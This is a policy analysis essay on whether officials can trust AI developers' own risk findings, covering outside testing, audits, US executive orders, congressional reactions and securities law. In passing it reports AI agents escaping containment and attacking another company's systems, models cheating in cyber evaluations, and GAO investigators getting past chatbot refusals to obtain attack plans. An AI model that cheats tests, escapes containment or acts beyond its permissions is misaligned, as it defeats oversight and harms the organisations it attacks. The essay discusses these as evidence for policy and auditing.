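Outsiders could in principle observe the behaviour in the previous cases. A company's claim about how much AI speeds up its own research is harder to check, because only the company sees the work and nobody knows how fast it would have gone without AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz cited METR's estimate of about 1.9 against a later version of Anthropic's claim that AI has not brought a lasting doubling of its research speed. The estimate is below 2, but it is so close, and its range extends so far above 2, that it gives little reason for confidence that the company hasn't crossed the threshold. The dispute is partly about whether a company can keep working until a doubling is clear or has to act unless it can rule one out.

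The two sides may also be measuring different things. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a research team's time and that AI makes it five times as fast. Coding now takes 8% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the team finishes in 68% of the time, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast overall. The company could truthfully tell investors that its coding was five times as fast and tell regulators that its research was well under twice as fast.

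Anthropic has an incentive to emphasise different figures to different audiences. In its prospectus, it promotes the idea of Claude helping to build its successors, while its safety policy imposes consequences if research speeds up too much. Nobody has shown that Anthropic manipulated either figure. METR wasn't measuring Opus 5.5, so the claim is disputed but not refuted.

### How far the record can be trusted

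The claims in these cases differ in whether they alarm or reassure, and the two kinds have fared differently.

| Claim | Kind | Who checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI did 90% of the work in an espionage campaign | Alarming | Researchers who had only the published report | Untestable from outside |
| Mythos Preview is a capable attacker | Alarming | AISI | Confirmed against weak defences |
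| No rival can match Mythos Preview | Flattering | AISI, AISLE | In serious doubt within about a month |
| Astra has reached the Critical level | Alarming | Irregular | Large increase confirmed, exact threshold less certain |
| Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol | Reassuring | AISI | Contradicted in one kind of simulation |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Alarming | Wijk and colleagues | Confirmed, with a different motive |
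| OpenAI's product safeguards would have caught the attack | Reassuring | Nobody named in either report | Unchecked |
| AI has not doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | Reassuring | METR, on a different model | Disputed |

None of the alarming claims turned out to be invented, which counts against the view that these findings are mostly marketing. The companies were less reliable when they compared themselves with rivals, explained why something had happened or offered reassurance, though outsiders have sometimes supported their reassurances, as the security experts did over the jailbreak of Fable 5.

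Eight claims from two companies are too few to estimate what percentage of developers' findings hold up when outsiders check them. The table has nothing from Google or Meta, and these cases became well known partly because people argued about them. A routine finding that an outsider confirmed would attract less attention.

The developers also decided who could check most of these claims. AISI, Irregular and METR all worked with a company's cooperation, while the critics without access could establish much less. A company that expects a bad result may never invite outsiders to check. Suppose a company has 20 findings, half of them exaggerated, and lets outsiders check eight of the sound ones but only two of the exaggerated ones. The outsiders would confirm 80% of the findings they checked, though only 50% of all the findings were sound.

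Alarming claims are easier to check than reassuring ones, because one completed attack proves that a model can carry out that attack under the test conditions, while no number of failed attempts proves that it can't. If testers try to defeat a safeguard 300 times and never succeed, the safeguard could still fail as often as 1% of the time, at 95% confidence. In a product used a million times a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures daily.

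Outside tests have faults too. AISI has found that models can do more when testers allow them more computing power, so a test that allows too little may make a dangerous model look safe. It has also seen models cheat in all of its cyber evaluations, which could make a weak model look strong if nobody noticed. When a developer and an outsider disagree, an official can't assume that the outsider is right.

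The record is least helpful on the dangers that are hardest to test. None of these cases concerns biological weapons, where a tester can't safely let a model carry out an attack to see whether it works. Success in predicting cyberattacks is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right to place Opus 5.5 below its higher weapons threshold.

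## What policymakers have believed and what they have done

Officials who read an alarming finding can reject it, accept it while distrusting the company that published it, or accept it and trust the company to manage the danger. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted the company's account of the danger but not its assurances about the safeguards. Most other reactions are harder to classify because officials often comment on the danger or the company, but not both.

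Officials' actions are an imperfect guide to their beliefs. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if a reported danger is real. It is worth taking whenever the danger is more than 1% likely, so an official who takes it may be convinced by the finding or may think it is probably wrong. Expensive measures are stronger evidence that officials believe a finding. Officials who believe a finding may also do nothing, because the president objects or because new rules might help China catch up.

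### Mythos Preview and the banks

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several large US banks in Washington. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to Finance News Network's *US Officials Warn Banks on AI Cyber Threat*. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs reportedly attended.

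Anthropic had claimed that the model could exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". It had also briefed senior officials well before the announcement, so Bessent and Powell were probably acting largely on Anthropic's account of its own model.

They had other reasons to worry, though, and Anthropic's finding was easier to believe because it confirmed what bankers already feared. Banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money, and threats to payment systems helped prompt Bessent's concern about AI, as Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, could not attend the meeting but had already told shareholders that AI would probably make cyber risk worse, according to Newsmax's *Scott Bessent Warns Banks on AI Cyber Threat* (2026).

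At the time, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials still took Anthropic's finding seriously, which suggests that they can separate a finding from their opinion of the company, at least when acting on it takes little effort. Meeting with bankers took little effort, and most of the advice would have been sensible even if Anthropic had exaggerated.

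Canadian officials and banks also began to review the risks, and British regulators prepared to discuss them with financial firms, according to Newsmax's *Bessent, Powell Warn Bank CEOs of AI Cyber Risk* (2026). Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that European governments sought access to models like Mythos for their own security tests. The requests suggest that they took Anthropic's claim seriously but did not want to rely on its word.

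The British government had its own evidence from AISI's tests of the model. The Australian government could also check OpenAI's later admission about the Medicare portal fairly well by examining its own servers. Governments without a testing body or a break-in to investigate had to either believe Anthropic or wait.

### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary review

In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The FDA must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the US. Axios reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks quickly played down the idea. Hassett later said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

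None of the three disputed what Mythos could do. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous autumn, now predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. He disagreed with Hassett about the remedy. He wanted the country to strengthen its defences and thought the American companies were not the real problem.

Officials scaled back the proposed government vetting of AI models as they argued about it. An early draft of an executive order would have made vetting mandatory before release, according to Tom's Hardware. A later version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). On June 2,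 he signed a version that limited the review to 30 days.

The review works in stages:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA sets a threshold on it, in consultation with other officials. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of such a model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it.
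4. The government helps the developer choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities could find software flaws and distribute fixes. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

In CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*, Trump says he postponed the earlier version of the order because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he did not want to endanger that lead. He did not say he doubted Anthropic. From April to June, then, the administration seems to have kept believing in the danger while becoming less willing to burden companies.

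The review gives officials a way to check developers' claims about hacking, and 30 days is about twice as long as METR had with Opus 5.5. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so officials cannot use it to check whether a developer is right about biological weapons or misalignment. A company that expects an embarrassing result can also decline to take part. The White House itself emphasised these limits in a post quoted in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." It said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

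Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried about how much discretion it gives the director of the NSA. He told CBN that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Ten days later, the government used export controls rather than the new review to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Officials had promised not to require permission before a release, but they could still use export controls to stop a model afterwards.

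The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced new agreements to test frontier models that spring. A few days later, its staff had to take the web page down and got no explanation, according to an Axios source. Officials were arguing about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should run such tests.

### Replies to Amodei's call for a slowdown

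On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing for slower AI development. Sam Altman also called for a slower pace. Their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had by then reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so members of Congress heard a general warning and specific admissions at about the same time.

President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. He seems to have been denying only the forecast of human extinction, since in his own June order he described advanced AI as a source of "new national security considerations". In *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026), Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House AI task force, interprets Trump's post as an attack on excessive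 regulation, not on all oversight.

Prior also relays several members' comments to Fox News Digital and describes a bill that two members were promoting that week.

| Member of the House | View of the danger | View of the companies | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troy Downing, Republican | Exaggerated for now | Suspects a hidden motive | No rush |
| Brad Knott, Republican | None reported | Suspects them of using government against rivals | Keep several competitors in the market |
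| Jimmy Patronis, Republican | Real enough to need a "kill switch" | None reported | Repeal the law that shields technology companies from liability for third parties' content |
| Ralph Norman, Republican | Too complex to judge quickly | None reported | Understand the subject first |
| Jay Obernolte, Republican | Recent "warning shots" were very concerning | None reported | Act soon, but avoid excessive regulation |
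| Mike Lawler, Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, Democrat | AI agents have escaped containment | None reported | Set standards for detecting and cutting off agents |

Downing, a former research scientist, gave the most developed argument for rejecting the warnings. He pointed out that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, and concluded that "there's something else going on there". His inference is weaker than it sounds. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to competitors, so its leaders could sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to go first. OpenAI had also paused some of its training the month before. The break-ins happened even if Downing is right about the executives' motives.

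Knott's suspicion resembles the charge of regulatory capture made by Cruz and Scott, and it concerns rules rather than test results.

Patronis doubted that Congress has the expertise to tell a new industry what to do, and Norman said legislators would have to understand the subject before acting. A legislator who can't assess a cyber test may judge the company's motives instead, because it is much easier to form an opinion about them. This might explain why so many comments are about the companies' motives and so few are about their findings, although reporters' questions probably contributed.

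Lawler and Gottheimer's bill depends relatively little on trusting developers, because the owner of a network would monitor and control the AI agents on it. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards that would let an organisation identify every agent on its network, check where it came from, watch it in real time and cut it off. If developers had exaggerated how often their agents escape, organisations would have spent money on tools they rarely needed, but they would also be better protected against escapes that developers had failed to notice.

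Congress did not settle on a response. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that House Speaker Mike Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI favoured bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would leave the industry to police itself. Williams (2026), in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*, reports that both Democrats and Republicans raised anxieties about AI when Bessent testified to a House committee that week.

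These remarks are a poor sample of officials' beliefs, because reporters tend to quote people with strong views and politicians choose what to say in public. Confidential interviews could give a more accurate picture. Wei and colleagues interviewed some people from government, but the interviews don't show whether those people believed developers' test results. The experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest were done with laboratory participants, and legislators may react differently because they have advisers and party positions to consider.

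### Anger at the messengers

By late October, some officials who broadly supported AI had lost patience with the people running the companies. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Curi that it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". He complained that the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" as they tried to persuade the public of AI's value. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to object to his "panic-inducing commentary".

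Curtis thought the companies were selling AI badly, and Moreno thought Amodei was frightening people. Neither senator, as quoted, claimed that a finding was false. But complaints like Moreno's give a company a reason to publish less. Curi concludes that the lesson for chief executives is to "do less". A company could follow that advice by giving fewer speeches about catastrophe while publishing the same system cards, and officials would lose little. But if it also stopped publishing alarming test results, officials would lose some of their best information about its models.

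Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, had a different complaint. He said executives such as Altman were asking the world to accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, and that "you cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe". Khanna was questioning the companies' right to decide how much risk is acceptable, and he could do so while accepting everything else in a risk report.

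Officials also judged companies by their lobbying. After Anthropic's draft bill drew criticism, one of the company's senior policy staff backed away from parts of it, which increased distrust in Washington, according to Curi. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly and a computer scientist, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. Changing position on a bill may make a company an unreliable political ally, but it is weak evidence about how the company scores its models on a biology test. Officials who deal with a company mostly through its lobbyists may not make that distinction.

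Distrust has led to some action. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on attacks by "rogue AI" for late September. An investigation is meant to obtain evidence that the companies have not volunteered, so officials can open one before deciding whether to believe what the companies have published.

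### Company findings in official documents

Official reports are a better guide than politicians' remarks to how governments use developers' findings, because report writers have to give their evidence. In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three senior academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The study was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

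The authors concluded that evidence had grown, even in the three months since their draft, that AI could help novices make weapons and that people could lose control of it. In support, they cited "frontier AI companies' own reporting":

- OpenAI had rated its model's risk as "Medium" for cybersecurity, for autonomy and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It later wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
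- Anthropic had reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. It then added these to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revised version might reach the critical level within months.

All of these findings are alarming, and several are forecasts about models that did not yet exist. Anthropic's forecast came true within about three months, but only in the company's own judgement, since it decided both what to predict and whether to apply the safeguards. Someone who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating in its forecast would also suspect it of exaggerating when it judged that the forecast had come true.

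Agreement between companies is more useful. Suppose an official starts with the earlier estimate of 0.2 that a danger is real and, as a sceptic might, gives each company's report a likelihood ratio of 2. One report raises the estimate to 0.33. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach the same conclusion independently, the ratios multiply to 4 and the estimate rises to 0.5. But both companies might be exaggerating for the same reason, or making the same mistake because they use similar tests. In that case, the second report adds less, and the estimate should be between 0.33 and 0.5.

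Bommasani and colleagues describe their approach as "trust but verify". They do not discount the companies' warnings for possible commercial motives, and they turn to tobacco and oil for lessons about what companies hide. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, oil companies had internal documents about the risks of climate change, and both played down the danger. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of having the same motives, but their choice of examples suggests that they worried more about missing or reassuring information than about false alarms. Those priorities are sensible for anyone convinced by the argument about admissions.

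They therefore proposed that governments require companies to publish safety information, protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and collect reports of harm after a model's release. They endorsed no particular bill, but three months later California's legislature passed SB 53, which addresses some of the same issues. California could not fully check the findings, and it responded mainly by demanding more information rather than by restricting models.

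They took much of their general account of AI risk from the first *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts found clear evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs and privacy violations, among other things. They considered the evidence unclear but growing for hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are the dangers system cards concentrate on. Governments therefore rely on developers most where they have the least other evidence.

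Company evidence can also reach officials without the company's name on it. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026), a brief on Trump's June order of the same name, committee staff wrote that frontier models can find unknown vulnerabilities and carry out complex cyber operations with little human input. They attributed this to the World Economic Forum and linked to a Forum article about Mythos. Much of the evidence behind that article presumably came from Anthropic.

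A member of Congress who reads the brief may not realise that the claim needs as much scrutiny as a company's announcement. Someone who has also read Anthropic's announcement may count the same evidence twice and estimate 0.5, when the single source behind both documents justifies only 0.33. Staff could prevent this by checking who ran the test behind each claim.

### A covert test of four chatbots

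The US government has also produced evidence without relying on developers' cooperation. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes the study, which the GAO made public on November 18.

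The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. At first, all four refused requests or removed information, and some of the companies' systems suspended accounts. But the investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience, and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

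This casts doubt on general assurances that safeguards reliably stop people from misusing chatbots. The study does not show how much the chatbots helped, because experienced investigators may have been able to write similar plans without them. Anthropic objected that the study was a snapshot with too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the chatbots, and the GAO agreed. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), OpenAI told ABC News that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its safeguards.

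OpenAI's reply is reasonable but is itself an unverified reassurance. The GAO published its findings about six months after the tests, and by then companies were releasing new models every month or so. An auditor this slow will be reporting on an old model, and the developer can answer that the new one is better.

The GAO also withheld its prompts and did not identify individual chatbots in its detailed findings. This was reasonable because a full account could help an attacker, but it means outsiders have to trust the GAO's description of its tests much as they have to trust a developer's. The GAO is easier to trust because it doesn't sell a model.

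Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator from New Hampshire who requested the study, treated it as conclusive. She said the threat was "no longer theoretical." She was about to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee and promised that one of its first hearings in the new Congress would be on AI risks.

### After the November elections

The elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Several of their senators had already accepted that the danger was serious. In late November, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. Mark Kelly of Arizona responded by calling for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was indefensible to delay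 legislation until the next year. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development.

The senators were reacting to what employees had told journalists, not to a published test. Anonymous employees risk less than Coxon and Kokotajlo did by speaking openly, and a reader can't tell how many of the two dozen had seen the same evidence. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. But none of them spoke for a company. Kelly's demand for outside examiners reflects both belief in the employees' alarm and reluctance to let their employers handle the response.

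By December, members of Congress were considering federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a requirement that companies remain able to shut down their systems. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they had not agreed which of these to pass, or whether a federal law should override state laws. Sanders had also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

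Some of the distrust in Washington that month had nothing to do with risk findings. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, "cannot be trusted" and that Congress had to pass laws to protect the country. She was responding to a hearing about Huang's alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy, which raised fears that powerful chips could end up in China. Concerns about Nvidia's chips are no reason to doubt an Anthropic system card, but they may make legislators less willing to let any technology company supervise itself.

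Voters are worried too. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Public opinion doesn't show whether officials believe developers' findings, but it does affect what politicians gain by speaking about AI. According to Curi, many Democrats saw the industry's mistakes as a chance for an easy political win. Republicans who call the danger exaggerated are siding with their president.

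Politicians' statements about AI therefore deserve the same scrutiny as the companies'. A Democrat who repeats a warning that voters already believe risks very little politically, and so does a Republican who repeats Trump's view. Obernolte's remark about "warning shots" is better evidence of sincere belief, because he made it the same week Trump called the threat a hoax. The same is true of the Republicans who, according to the Associated Press, have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development despite Trump's opposition.

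## How outside testing, audits and legal penalties change what a company's word is worth

Officials who can't tell whether an AI company is sincere can try to rely less on its sincerity. Outsiders can test the model themselves, audit the company's evidence and practices, or punish it for false or missing statements. Banks have similar protections when they lend to a business. They seldom know its finance director well, but they know that an auditor has examined the accounts and that the director could go to prison for faking them.

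Outside testing mainly helps officials trust a particular result. If AISI runs an attack simulation and gets roughly the score a developer reported, officials don't have to rely on the developer's word for that score. Testers can also disagree with the company about what the score means. But they usually see only the model the company gave them, so a matching score is poor evidence that the company has published everything it knows.

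Audits are better evidence that a company's report is complete, because auditors look at records the company did not publish. They can find out whether staff ran a test and left it out of the system card. Penalties also encourage complete reporting, because an executive who knows about an unpublished problem may fear them even when no outsider suspects it exists.

None of these methods can establish that an official should accept a company's policy decision. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic followed its own rules when it released Opus 5.5, but whether the public should bear the remaining risk is a political question.

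### How much an auditor would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves.

| Level | Time | Access | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
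| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews with staff | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
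| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, surprise visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. In an AAL-1 audit, they rely heavily on what staff tell them. In an AAL-2 audit, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that customers are getting the same model they examined, but they assume the records they sampled are typical. A clean AAL-2 audit should therefore reassure someone who thinks a developer is careless, but not someone who thinks it is lying. AAL-4 audits are for people who expect determined cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

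They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic took in about $5 million an hour in the first nine months of 2026, so a large developer should be able to afford any of these. Protecting trade secrets while outsiders inspect the company is harder, and proving that the company has no hidden training run is harder still.

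Most outside checks so far have been modest by this standard. METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 were somewhat short even for AAL-1. Wijk and colleagues' six-day investigation at OpenAI came closer to AAL-2, because they interviewed staff and tested whether the records they received were complete. They could investigate in that depth partly because they were examining one incident rather than the whole company.

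A narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose auditors had checked Anthropic's biological-weapons filters in 2025 by sending dangerous questions to its public product. They might have found the filters working well, while the company's contractors were having millions of chats with no such filters. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion about the whole company drawn from one part of it. They describe several others:

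- A company can change a filter's settings, or give a model new tools, after the auditors have left.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when it works as an agent.
- A developer may guard its public product well but its model weights badly. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

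Anthropic evidently worries about theft of its model weights. It delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened protection for them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should assume the worst when a company withholds something from them without adequate justification, as financial auditors sometimes do. Grossman and Milgrom's argument that silence is bad news is stronger in an audit, because an auditor who has asked for a particular log knows that it exists and that the company won't hand it over.

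Some of the people recommending more audits could benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and at the AI Underwriting Company. That is a reason to check whether the higher audit levels are worth the cost, but a three-week test still can't rule out fraud.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission for access, and often for publication too. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Opus 5.5, and could have vetoed the review of its August risk report. Some control is reasonable, since an evaluator may have misunderstood something or included a detail that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

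A favourable audit report is still informative when the company could have vetoed its publication. In an earlier example, a company's reassurance lowered an official's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.2 to about 0.14. Suppose an auditor who clears 95% of safe models and 15% of dangerous ones then clears this model. The estimate should fall to about 0.02. The company's power to suppress a bad report doesn't affect this estimate, because it doesn't change how likely the auditor was to clear the model.

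But a company with a veto can suppress a bad report and hire another auditor. If it tries up to three auditors, and their mistakes are independent, it can get a clean report for a dangerous model about 39% of the time. An official who sees only the clean report should then lower the estimate to about 0.06. The official has to know how many auditors the company hired to tell whether a clean report came from the only audit or followed suppressed ones. Developers could announce each audit before it starts, which would cost them almost nothing.

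Auditors paid by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of their contracts so that companies can't shop for lenient ones, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. Someone other than the company would have to pay for AAL-3 audits. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the firms auditing American public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

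In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will take this step alone but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

Embedded evaluators could overcome some of the limits of a short visit. Someone there all year could notice that a test had disappeared from the schedule and ask a researcher about it over lunch.

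The evaluators would also depend on the company for their daily access. If it could end the arrangement at any time, they might avoid asking about the subjects most likely to get them removed. They might also come to like their colleagues and share their assumptions. Before giving much weight to these pledges, an official should find out who picks the evaluators, who pays them, which records they can open without asking and whether they can publish criticism the company dislikes. An evaluator who can't open records freely or publish such criticism might be less independent than an outside critic, even after years at the company.

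### What the law requires

The law can require outside checks and punish companies for misleading statements, but existing rules vary widely in how far they go.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | How authorities can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements |
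| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish similar documents, send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Developers may not mislead the state in what they send it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo outside audits from 2028 | Auditors check the company's compliance |
| European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and report serious incidents | Since August 2026, the European Commission can demand documents, test models and impose fines |
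| White House accord, September 2026 | Maintain internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None, because the accord is voluntary |

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The exception is sensible, since few companies would publish any risk rating without it, but it means that a company that sincerely and reasonably rated a risk as "low" would not have broken the law if the risk turned out to be high.

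*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that the RAISE Act will require developers to send New York officials confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Officials will be able to compare these summaries with the public documents. Developers will have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A system card can serve as the public report on a new model. Developers must also publish and explain any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, which should help anyone who wants to know why a company has moved a threshold, as Anthropic did in 2026.

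California and New York rely mainly on what developers tell them. The European Commission depends less on a company's honesty because it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also impose larger fines. California's maximum is $1 million, about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, while the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, which would limit a Commission fine in 2026 to about $138 million. A fine in 2027 could be more than $1 billion because the company has grown so fast.

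Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It could still have some indirect legal effect, because a company that falsely tells customers or shareholders it has an external auditor with full access may have broken existing laws against deception.

The American rules could also change before they have much effect. Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules of this kind, so it might end New York's 72-hour deadline and the audits in Illinois.

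### What investors can punish

Anthropic's share sale gave many new shareholders the right to sue over what the company publishes. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can recover losses if the prospectus contained a material false statement or omitted a fact that investors needed. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

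If the share price fell to $60 after a hidden safety failure came to light, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $22 billion across the shares that Anthropic sold. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something else had caused part of the fall, but even a small fraction of $22 billion would far exceed any fine in California. Investors have few other ways to discipline the company. thezvi explains that the founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so the other shareholders can't outvote them.

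Investors can sue a company for exaggerating its models' dangers as well as for hiding them. Someone might buy shares because a company claimed that no rival's model could match its own at hacking, then lose money when the claim proved false. Someone else might sell after a false alarm and miss the recovery. The seller's case would be hard to win, because people who trade after a share offering usually have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Still, the risk of being sued gives companies a reason to avoid both overstating and understating the danger.

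A lawsuit over a self-driving car shows how investors can use a company's own records against it. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It had to tell regulators what really happened, but the public learned the full story only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed key claims to proceed. According to Pao and colleagues, the court compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found that they differed enough to support an allegation of deliberate deception. An AI developer could face the same comparison if it sends New York a frank incident report but publishes a reassuring one.

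The judge also ruled that investors could not sue over Cruise's phrase "fully driverless", because a reasonable person would have understood it to mean only that there was no safety driver in the car. They could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition in an industry standard. OpenAI's "Critical" level and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold also have definitions, although the companies wrote them. If a court treated these terms the same way, a company would take a legal risk by saying a model had not reached one of the thresholds, and officials could give that statement a little more credit.

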